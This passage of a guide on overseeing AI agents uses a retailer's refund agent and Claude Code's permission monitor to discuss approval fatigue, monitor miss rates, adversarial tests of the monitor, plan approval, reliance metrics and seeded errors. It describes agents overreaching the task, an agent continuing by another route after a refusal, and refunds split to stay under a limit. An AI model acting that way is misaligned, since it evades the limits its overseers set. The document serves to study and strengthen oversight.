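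The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's monitor blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The monitor's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the monitor had allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures.

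| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either one could stop a command, people and the monitor together would catch 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the monitor alone. If the testers had caught the monitor's misses at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. They caught 6, so the commands the monitor missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

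The experiment's reported results do not include how many harmless commands the testers or the monitor blocked. A tester who blocked every command would have scored 100% but been useless in practice. Other tests by the company suggest that the monitor rarely blocks harmless actions, but there is no comparable figure for the testers.

The 13.6% may also not apply to people at work. Anthropic published it in the article announcing that the monitor would replace most prompts by default, so the company had an interest in the result. The testers were paid to finish a task in an environment built for a study, so they were not protecting their own code. Someone who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

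The fall from 17% to 5% also needs some caution. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures come from different people at different points in a session. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve things from the start.

### What the usage figures add

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. As with doctors' override rates, the figure alone is weak evidence of this, because most requests are probably harmless.

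The rejection rate for plans is hard to interpret because people have more reasons to reject a plan. A user who wanted to change one line might reject a harmless plan to rewrite three files, as a normal way to ask for a better one. A difference in rejection rates therefore cannot prove that people pay more attention to plans, though they may well do so.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Without a monitor, then, many users would realistically have had no check at all.

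Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the monitor. But users chose which mode to work in, and a language model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

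Outside tests have found weaknesses in the monitor. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, attacked it with artificial examples. The monitor missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. AmPermBench, an independent stress test, used deliberately ambiguous instructions and found that automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

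In October, Anthropic announced that the monitor would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, although the published data cover only Claude Code. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. This is sensible, but those reviewers have to be more careful than the people who let 86% of the dangerous commands through by clicking.

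### An independent comparison using everyday tasks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three of these arrangements in a study of 113 people who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were *overreach*, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for.

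One group approved every action by hand. For the second group, a language model allowed some actions and escalated the rest. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| | Every action by hand | Model escalates | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
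| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In Yan's experiment, people approving by hand blocked 59.6% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's. The tasks were too different to isolate the reason, but Yan's was easier in several ways. It had only 18 prompts, more than a third of them concerned overreach, and each described the action in plain language. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, and people often miss rare targets.

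The model in the second group escalated all seven overreach actions, but people then approved 46.1% of them. When a monitor only asks a person, many of the actions it catches can still go ahead. Claude Code's monitor instead blocks the action and tells the agent to find another way.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes, however, because Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, even if the participant wanted it. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, and 84% of the people in the second group approved it, perhaps because they found it helpful. Excluding that action, the group blocked 60% of the overreach.

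The standing rules protected people least, mainly because participants avoided making firm ones. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about as a result. Some had said before the simulation that the agent should never take certain actions, but when prompted about 56 of those actions, they approved 24. People still felt about as much in control with standing rules as with the other arrangements.

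Only the difference between standing rules and approval by hand remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Some people in the standing-rules group joined later without random assignment, but the original random sample gave a similar result. The experiment does not show why people with standing rules approved more. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk.

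"Ask" is a poor compromise for actions the retailer's agent should never take. In Yan's simulated day, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing the tasks required, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. If the agent has no reason to read employees' messages, the retailer should block that access rather than rely on someone to refuse each request.

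### How developers say they handle permission requests

Two surveys from 2026 describe how people who use coding agents deal with prompts. Both rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so their percentages may not hold for developers in general.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee said of the repeated requests, "I stopped caring". Yu and colleagues found that people reviewing agents' code also approved more over time.

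Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, from reading password files to running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could explain.

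An agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the code it writes. If an agent copies a password to an outside website and then writes a flawless program, a developer who reads every line will not find out about the password. The retailer could miss a problem in the same way if it carefully checks the agent's replies to customers but not which records the agent opened to write them.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a reason not to rely on warnings alone, though it does not mean that learning about incidents makes people careless.

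The same survey also suggests when developers would welcome prompts. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a bad approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands. Most wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and when their instructions were ambiguous. A question such as "Do you count the 30 days from purchase or from delivery?" makes better use of the team leader's time than a request for permission to run another routine search, because she knows something the agent does not.

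### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Reading an approval prompt carefully does not help if the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. Weaknesses in human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect.

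For example, an approval prompt may show the command `python3 setup.py`, which is commonly used to install a program. Whoever approves it also approves everything in the file `setup.py`, which the prompt does not show. The file could install the program, delete a folder or both, and the reviewer could not tell which by reading the prompt more carefully.

These reports cannot show how often approval prompts fail, because people seldom write publicly about a prompt that worked. But a single approval can have lasting consequences. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks with known outcomes, 40% caused irreversible harm, 29% took substantial work to repair and 31% were easy to undo.

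Sometimes a reviewer needs to know more than the exact effect of a single action. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent copies individual invoices into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the request to what happened earlier.

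They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people seeing each kind. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
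| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version told the reviewer that the attachment came from the individual invoices and that approving the request would send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but Hossain and colleagues estimate that the effect could range from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the stated consequence.

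The researchers also made sure that the statements in this experiment were correct. A working dashboard would need software to produce them, and the researchers' software detected 89% of 120 violations in a separate test. If the software misses a connection, the reviewer may see a clear and reassuring prompt that leaves out the problem.

The retailer's £200 limit has a similar gap. The agent could refund £570 to one customer in three payments of £190, and the team leader would never see a prompt. The software should count all recent refunds to a customer towards the limit. The third request could then read: "Refund £190 to this customer. Third refund this week, £570 in total. You can cancel it until 6 p.m." Nobody has tested this wording, but it tells the team leader the total and how long she has to change her mind. Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether an action can be undone,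 and how.

In this experiment, the median time to read a prompt doubled when it stated the consequence instead of giving a short description. Forty such decisions would take 22 minutes instead of 11, so the retailer will have to show fewer prompts if it wants people to read the better, longer ones.

Making more actions reversible can reduce the number of approvals needed. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The user reviews the actual changes at the end instead of guessing the effect of each command. The agents could also inspect their own changes, and in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects, they noticed the harm and reversed it. On 112 routine tasks, they succeeded as often as with the usual setup and interrupted the user less. The researchers designed both the system and the tests, so an independent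 trial would be useful.

Holding back an agent's changes cannot undo a leak, such as an outsider seeing a password, so the file system still requires the user's approval before an agent reads sensitive files. The retailer could likewise hold refunds until an evening payment run and block the agent's access to records it does not need.

### Approving the plan before the work

A single refund hardly needs a plan, but a larger job might. Suppose the retailer asks its agent to refund everyone who bought a coat from a faulty batch. The team leader could approve one plan to find the orders, exclude those already refunded and refund the rest, instead of approving 300 separate payments.

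*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in planning helps people judge an agent. The study gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight, with an agent built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. Some participants could edit the agent's plan and others had to accept it. Some could also check and correct each action as the agent worked, while others watched it run automatically.

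The researchers counted people's trust as calibrated when they trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. By that measure, trust was calibrated about half the time, whether or not people could edit the plan. Three of the six plans were flawed, and people judged these correctly only 3% to 27% of the time, depending on the task and the group. Most people trusted plans that looked plausible.

This measure is strict because it counts a plan as flawed if any necessary detail is missing or wrong. But some of the flaws mattered. One plan put two currency exchanges into a single step, and the agent carried out only one. Nobody completed this task without being able to edit the plan, and only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit it succeeded.

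Editing could also make results worse. The plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and people who could edit it succeeded 75% to 82% of the time, compared with 89% to 95% for those who could not. Checking each action helped most when the task was planning a trip, where the agent often chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. Checking raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%, although most people still let the mistake through. He and colleagues also found that taking part in planning or execution was more mentally demanding.

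Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people are willing to engage with a plan. The experiment by He suggests that this engagement does not reliably reveal mistakes. Approving a plan is a good way to settle what the agent should do, such as whether the coat refunds should include postage. The team leader still needs to check the final list of customers and amounts before any money is sent, because she cannot tell from the plan whether the agent found the right orders.

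### Asking the reviewer to decide first

Another way to prevent automatic approval is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this approach, called *cognitive forcing*, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One version had people make their own decision before they saw the AI's. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people liked it less.

For a large refund, the dashboard could show the team leader the order, the courier's record and the returns policy, then ask her how much the customer should receive. It would show the agent's figure only after she had entered her own. If she entered £240 and the agent proposed £420, she would have a reason to look again. With an ordinary approval prompt, she might have accepted £420 because nothing about it looked wrong.

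This does not suit every action. She can work out a refund from the records, but she could not predict which command a coding agent should run next, so asking her to would waste her time. It also takes about as long as handling the refund herself, which may be acceptable for five large refunds a day but not for forty small ones. If the retailer used it everywhere, people who disliked it might enter a quick guess or look for a way to turn it off.

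Simple obstacles, such as a three-second delay or a second "Are you sure?" button, are less promising. They add effort without giving the reviewer anything new to think about, and she can wait out a delay while looking at something else. A forced decision is useful because the software can compare the reviewer's answer with the agent's.

### How much to leave to the monitor

Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people involved. A monitor must infer what the user wants from instructions that are often vague, and only the user knows some of the missing information. An attacker who can mislead the agent with hidden instructions may also mislead a monitor built on a similar language model. A written limit, such as a list of permitted folders, avoids both problems because simple software can enforce it.

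Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. In most of the misses it examined, the monitor wrongly treated the user as having agreed, and the user would have known that they had not.

Wang and her colleagues also point out that all 21 products kept people involved, and none relied entirely on a language model to infer what the user wanted. That argument has weakened since April, because one of the most widely used coding agents now relies on a monitor by default. Even before then, common practice showed only what companies were willing to release, which isn't evidence of how well it worked.

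The argument for replacing most prompts is that people miss many dangerous requests, seem to miss more as the prompts accumulate, and often switch the prompts off. A prompt that nobody reads can also do harm by making it look as if a person has accepted responsibility. If an action goes wrong, the team leader will be on record as having approved it, even if she had answered 200 prompts that day and this one gave her almost no information.

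These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the case for human involvement is strongest for setting limits, explaining what the user wants and judging a few serious actions with good evidence, and weakest for clicking through routine requests. A monitor can handle most of those routine requests, provided the company has measured the monitor's error rates on its own agent's work and keeps checking a sample of the actions the monitor allows.

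A monitor can raise the approval limit by blocking wrongful refunds before they reach a person. In the earlier example, one refund in 20 is wrongful and a £2 check catches 80% of those, so without a monitor, checking pays for itself on any refund above £50 (£2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8)). If a monitor first blocks 89% of the wrongful refunds, only 11% of them reach her, and the threshold rises to about £455. The retailer could then raise its limit from £200 to around £450 and give her more time for each remaining request.

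The 89% in this calculation comes from dangerous coding commands, so the retailer would need its own figure for refunds. The 80% is probably optimistic, since Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of the commands that had got past the monitor. If the team leader does little better, the retailer should give her better evidence before asking her to approve more actions.

### Choose by reversibility, reach and frequency

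*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do.

The retailer should also consider how often an action occurs, because people will give less attention to a prompt that appears a hundred times a day than to one that appears once a month. For a frequent action, the retailer should first try to make it reversible, set a firm limit or have a monitor check it. This table applies all three considerations to the retailer's agent, with invented frequencies.

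| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Reach | How often | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order a customer is asking about | There is nothing to undo if the details go only to that customer | One customer | 1,000 a day | Allow it, with software limiting the agent to that customer's records |
| Refund £60 | Yes, until the evening payment run | One customer, small loss | 100 a day | Let the monitor decide, hold the payment until the evening and check a random sample |
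| Refund £600 | Yes, until the evening payment run | One customer, larger loss | 5 a day | The team leader works out the amount from the records, then sees the agent's figure and approves or rejects it |
| Change the returns policy on the website | Partly: staff can restore the page, but some customers may already have relied on it | Every customer | A few times a year | The agent prepares a draft, and a person who knows the policy compares it with the current page before publishing it |
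| Send customer records to an address outside the company | No | Possibly every customer | Almost never for a good reason | Block it, and have an authorised employee handle any legitimate request without the agent |

The software should record what each refusal covers. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. He could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had set. If the team leader rejects a £600 refund because the coat came back damaged, the agent should not offer the customer £600 in store credit instead. The dashboard could give her two buttons, one to reject this payment and another to reject any compensation for this return.

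Which actions need approval also depends on how the retailer's systems work. If the retailer starts paying refunds instantly, it can no longer cancel a £60 refund before the evening and would have to recover the money from the customer. A mistake repeated across a hundred refunds would be much harder to correct. The retailer could keep a short delay, set a lower daily limit on what the agent can pay out, or accept the extra losses. Sending the team leader a hundred more prompts a day would probably protect the retailer less than any other safeguard.

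## Test whether people rely on the dashboard to the right degree

Limits, prompts and better evidence help only if the retailer's staff use them well. A company can learn little about whether they do from the figures that are easiest to collect.

### 94% agreement and 36 missed errors

Suppose the judge passes 900 answers, and 45 of them are bad. A reviewer reads all 900 and overrides the judge on 52.

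| | Bad answers | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides the judge | 9 | 43 | 52 |
| Reviewer agrees with the judge | 36 | 812 | 848 |
| Total | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The reviewer catches only 9 of the 45 bad answers, or 20%, even though her overall rates look good. She agrees with the judge 94% of the time, which could suggest that the judge is good, that she is careful, or both. Her override rate also looks right, because she rejects 6% of the answers and 5% are bad.

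Another reviewer could override 40 bad answers and 12 good ones. He would have the same agreement and override rates, but he would catch 89% of the errors. To tell the two reviewers apart, somebody has to find out which answers were bad.

The first reviewer's work makes the verdicts less accurate. Her review raises the number of wrong verdicts from 45 to 79, because she caught only 9 of the 45 bad answers the judge had approved, missed the other 36, and rejected 43 good ones. Her work may still be worthwhile, since a false promise can do far more harm than an unnecessary rejection. Leaving aside her time, she does more good than harm if letting a bad answer through is more than about 4.8 times (43 ÷ 9) as harmful as rejecting a good one.

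Trust questionnaires can also mislead, because a dashboard that gets people to check the evidence could score worse than one that merely persuades them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the AI's explanations more tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on it less.

### Split reliance by whether the signal was right

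*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures of reliance that need a record of what each participant would have decided alone. Participants make a decision, see the AI's answer and then decide again. The measures leave out cases where the first decision matched the AI's answer, because nobody can tell whether the participant relied on it.

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases where she was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which she switches to the AI's answer.
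- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases where she was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which she keeps her own answer.

Suppose the team leader decides 100 returns disputes this way, either allowing or refusing each refund. She and the agent initially agree on 60, and they are right about 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40.

| | Agent right, team leader wrong | Team leader right, agent wrong |
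|---|---|---|
| She follows the agent | 14 | 6 |
| She keeps her own answer | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 16 |

Her relative AI reliance is 14 out of 24, or 58%, and her relative self-reliance is 10 out of 16, or about 63%. She often rejects correct advice and often accepts wrong advice.

Schemmer and colleagues used these measures to test explanations with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, though the increase was only borderline statistically significant. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it, a difference that chance could explain. Trust ratings hardly differed, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

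A design can improve one measure and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept more correct advice than explanations based on features alone. But people who saw examples kept fewer of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. Both effects are uncertain and could plausibly range from one point or less to more than 20 points.

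Even a combined score can mislead, because it can rise when people get no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

Asking people to decide first also changes their behaviour, because it is a form of cognitive forcing. The team leader will probably rely on the agent more carefully in the test than in everyday work. The retailer could instead give the same cases to two randomly chosen groups, one with the signal and one without. This would show how much the signal helps when it is right and how much it harms when it is wrong, though not who changed their mind.

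Raees and Papangelis found that researchers label the same behaviour differently, so anyone comparing published results should check the definitions. When a person starts out wrong and switches to correct advice, some researchers call this "appropriate reliance" and others call it "beneficial over-reliance". Publishing the counts, as in the table above, avoids this confusion.

### Separate the amount of reliance from the choice of cases

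The team leader followed the agent in 20 of the 40 disputes on which they disagreed. The agent was right in 24, so she may need to trust it only a little more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to check this by comparing her result with three others.

| Way of deciding | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always follow whichever is better overall, here the agent | 50 + 24 = 74 |
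| Benchmark: follow whichever is right in each case | 50 + 40 = 90 |
| Follow the agent in 20 disagreements, but choose the best 20 | 50 + 20 + 16 = 86 |
| What the team leader did | 50 + 14 + 10 = 74 |

In the third row, she follows the agent as often as she actually did, but only when it is right. She still loses four answers because the agent was right 24 times and she followed it only 20 times.

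The gap between the benchmark and the baseline, 16 answers, is the most that she and the agent could gain by working together. Guo and colleagues divide what she failed to gain into two losses:

reliance loss = (90 − 86) / 16 = 25%

discrimination loss = (86 − 74) / 16 = 75%

*Reliance loss* comes from following the agent too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases, and here it is three times as large. The team leader therefore needs a better way to tell good answers from bad, such as a link to the courier's record. Telling her to trust the agent more would not solve the problem. If she followed it in exactly 24 disagreements but picked them at random, she would get only about 71 answers right.

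Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the logic questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more.

The benchmark of 90 is generous because it assumes that the team leader could always tell from the screen who was right. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper limit. To get a lower benchmark, they group similar cases and choose the better source for each group. The retailer could group cases by type of dispute, though it would need enough of each type. It could also count money instead of right answers, so that a wrongful £600 refund matters more than a wrongful £20 one.

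### Compare the person, the signal and the pair

The team leader would have been right 66 times on her own. With the agent she was right 74 times, but the agent alone would also have been right 74 times. A company that compared only the first two figures would conclude that the arrangement worked well and miss that her involvement had added nothing to accuracy.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI, people alone and AI alone across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* of 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). The pair beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

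Two tasks from one of those experiments show the difference. The AI was 73% accurate on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. This fits the earlier finding that knowledge of the rules affected reviewers' accuracy more than extra work did. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

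Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. People again did better with AI than without it (0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35).

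In these experiments, people gained more from AI when it explained itself, and pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Both findings are correlations, so other features of the experiments may explain them. The retailer could still test having the agent calculate the refund and a person decide whether a coat is damaged, instead of having both decide the whole case.

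AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this update. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are provisional. The general pattern is more credible because it matches the 2024 result, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

These averages aren't enough to decide whether a company should employ reviewers. A reviewer may slightly lower overall accuracy and still justify her salary by preventing one disaster a year. But the company should then test whether she would catch that disaster, and it can't learn this from ordinary work because disasters are too rare.

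### Plant known errors in ordinary work

Airports deal with the same shortage by using *threat image projection*. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software identifies the threat as artificial and shows whether she caught it. This gives managers a record of what screeners catch and gives screeners practice at finding objects they otherwise almost never see.

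A dashboard can use *seeded cases*, known errors placed among ordinary items, in much the same way.

1. Take errors from complaints and audits, and rebuild each one with a different customer, product and amount.
2. Ask someone who knows the policy to confirm that each case contains the intended error and that a reviewer could find it using the dashboard.
3. Give most seeds a high score and no alert, because the purpose is to see what people do when the signal is wrong.
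4. Make sure the software will stop any payment or message if a reviewer approves a seed, and leave seeds out of the agent's own statistics.
5. Tell reviewers that seeds exist, but not when they will appear.
6. Insert them at random times, including the end of a shift.
7. Record how many good items each reviewer rejects too, since someone who rejects everything will catch every seed.

**Rate.** More seeds give faster results but make the work less realistic. Suppose the team leader gets 40 refund requests a day and one in 200 is wrongful, so she sees about one wrongful request a week. Adding one seed a day would make bad requests about six times as common. People catch a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so the seeds would probably raise the share of bad requests she catches. That helps while the seeding continues, but the retailer should not assume that she will stay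 as alert after it stops.

Reviewers can learn from the test if they are told the correct answer right after each decision. People in the silent-defect study caught more errors after seeing how their earlier attempts had performed. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets. Most failed, but a short burst of searches with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. The team leader could start her shift with ten practice requests, half of them bad. The retailer should analyse these separately from the seeds in her ordinary queue, because she knows the practice set contains many errors.

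**Sample size.** If she catches 4 seeds out of 20, her measured rate is 20%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. If she catches 8 out of 20 the next month, chance could easily explain the improvement. Catching 20 out of 100 would narrow the range to 13–29%. At one seed a day, that would take one reviewer about five months or five reviewers about one month. It is reasonable to pool the reviewers' results to judge the dashboard, although the margin should be wider if the reviewers differ a lot. A month of seeds is far too few to rank individual reviewers.

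Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds instead of finding errors. An engineer's invented customers may have no order history, or their order numbers may all come from the same range. Reviewers may also warn each other about a seed they have seen. Before using a batch, the retailer can mix it with real cases and ask a few experienced staff to pick out the seeds. If they do better than chance, the seeds need more work.

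The retailer can later compare how often the team leader catches seeds and real errors. If an audit of approved and rejected requests shows that she catches 20% of real errors but 60% of seeds, the seeds are too easy or too recognisable. Even realistic seeds test only known kinds of mistake, so the retailer needs the audits as well.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that reviewers who miss them should get a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may later use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may start rejecting anything unusual. Before it collects any results, the retailer should decide who can see those of individual reviewers.

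### Keep reviewers able to do the work

A reviewer who catches 4 of 20 seeds may have a poor dashboard, or she may be tired or out of practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can cause both fatigue and loss of skill. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Monitoring is tiring, and the operator no longer practises the skills needed in an emergency. Operators of highly automated systems may therefore need more training than their predecessors. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator.

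Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about AI agents, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate their work get less practice at gathering and questioning evidence, and they need those skills to check the agent. The agent could also get worse. If the retailer trained it on answers that reviewers had approved, the 36 bad answers in the earlier example would count as good ones, and the agent could learn to write the kind of answer that tired people approve.

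This warning is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from people using AI to do a task rather than supervising it. Some of it is people's own reports of losing concentration. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connections between brain regions, but this does not show that they had become worse at finding errors.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

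Critics of the argument expect people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge the pages a search engine returns, but an agent asks them to authorise a series of actions that may be hard to follow. Neither side has tracked the same reviewers of AI agents over several years, so the retailer will have to watch for a decline itself.

*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 people managed a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. The retailer's training should likewise include cases where the judge is wrong, cases where the summary omits something, and cases where a check passes but misses the problem.

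Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation and breaks, but their paper is an argument and doesn't test either. Attention fell during Anthropic's approval experiment, so breaks seem sensible, but the experiment doesn't show how long or frequent they should be. The retailer could compare how many seeds people catch in the first and last hours of a shift, then try shorter shifts in alternate weeks. It should rotate in only people who know the returns policy, because replacing a tired expert with a rested beginner could make things worse.

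Each week, the team leader could settle five disputes from the records alone before seeing the agent's answer. At 15 minutes each, this would take 75 minutes. It would keep her in practice and supply the "person alone" figure for the three-way comparison. If that figure fell over several months and the disputes had not become harder, it would be an early sign that she was losing skill.

Pay and targets can also affect the catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues advise against giving oversight to someone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. If the team leader's bonus depends on clearing refunds quickly, a low catch rate may be due more to the bonus than to the dashboard.

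### Estimating trust during use

Seeds take weeks to give a clear result, so a running estimate of each person's trust would be useful if accurate. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a prototype chatbot designed to produce one.

The software keeps two scores between 0 and 1, one for the person's trust in the chatbot and one for the chatbot's trustworthiness. The trust score starts from a questionnaire and changes after each chatbot answer, with about 85% of the weight on whether the person accepts the answer and 15% on their ratings. The trustworthiness score changes when evidence about an answer arrives. If the trust score is higher than the trustworthiness score by more than a set margin, the software treats this as overtrust and warns the person to verify the output. If it is lower by more than that margin, the software encourages them to rely on the chatbot.

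Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance and law, producing 144 recorded steps. The trial showed that the parts could work together, but also that the estimates had serious problems.

- A hidden researcher decided whether each event should raise or lower the chatbot's score, and by how much. The software did not measure trustworthiness itself.
- The chatbot's score started at 0.925, its underlying model's result on a general knowledge benchmark. People's questionnaire scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so all 15 sessions began in "under-trust" before anyone had asked a question.
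- The software detected a mismatch on 103 of the 144 steps. Ding and colleagues had set the strictest margin for legal tasks, yet those tasks triggered it least often.
- When the researchers made the chatbot worse, the estimate of the person's trust did not change in 16 of 25 cases.
- A warning to verify the output, shown alone, left that estimate unchanged on 21 of 26 steps.

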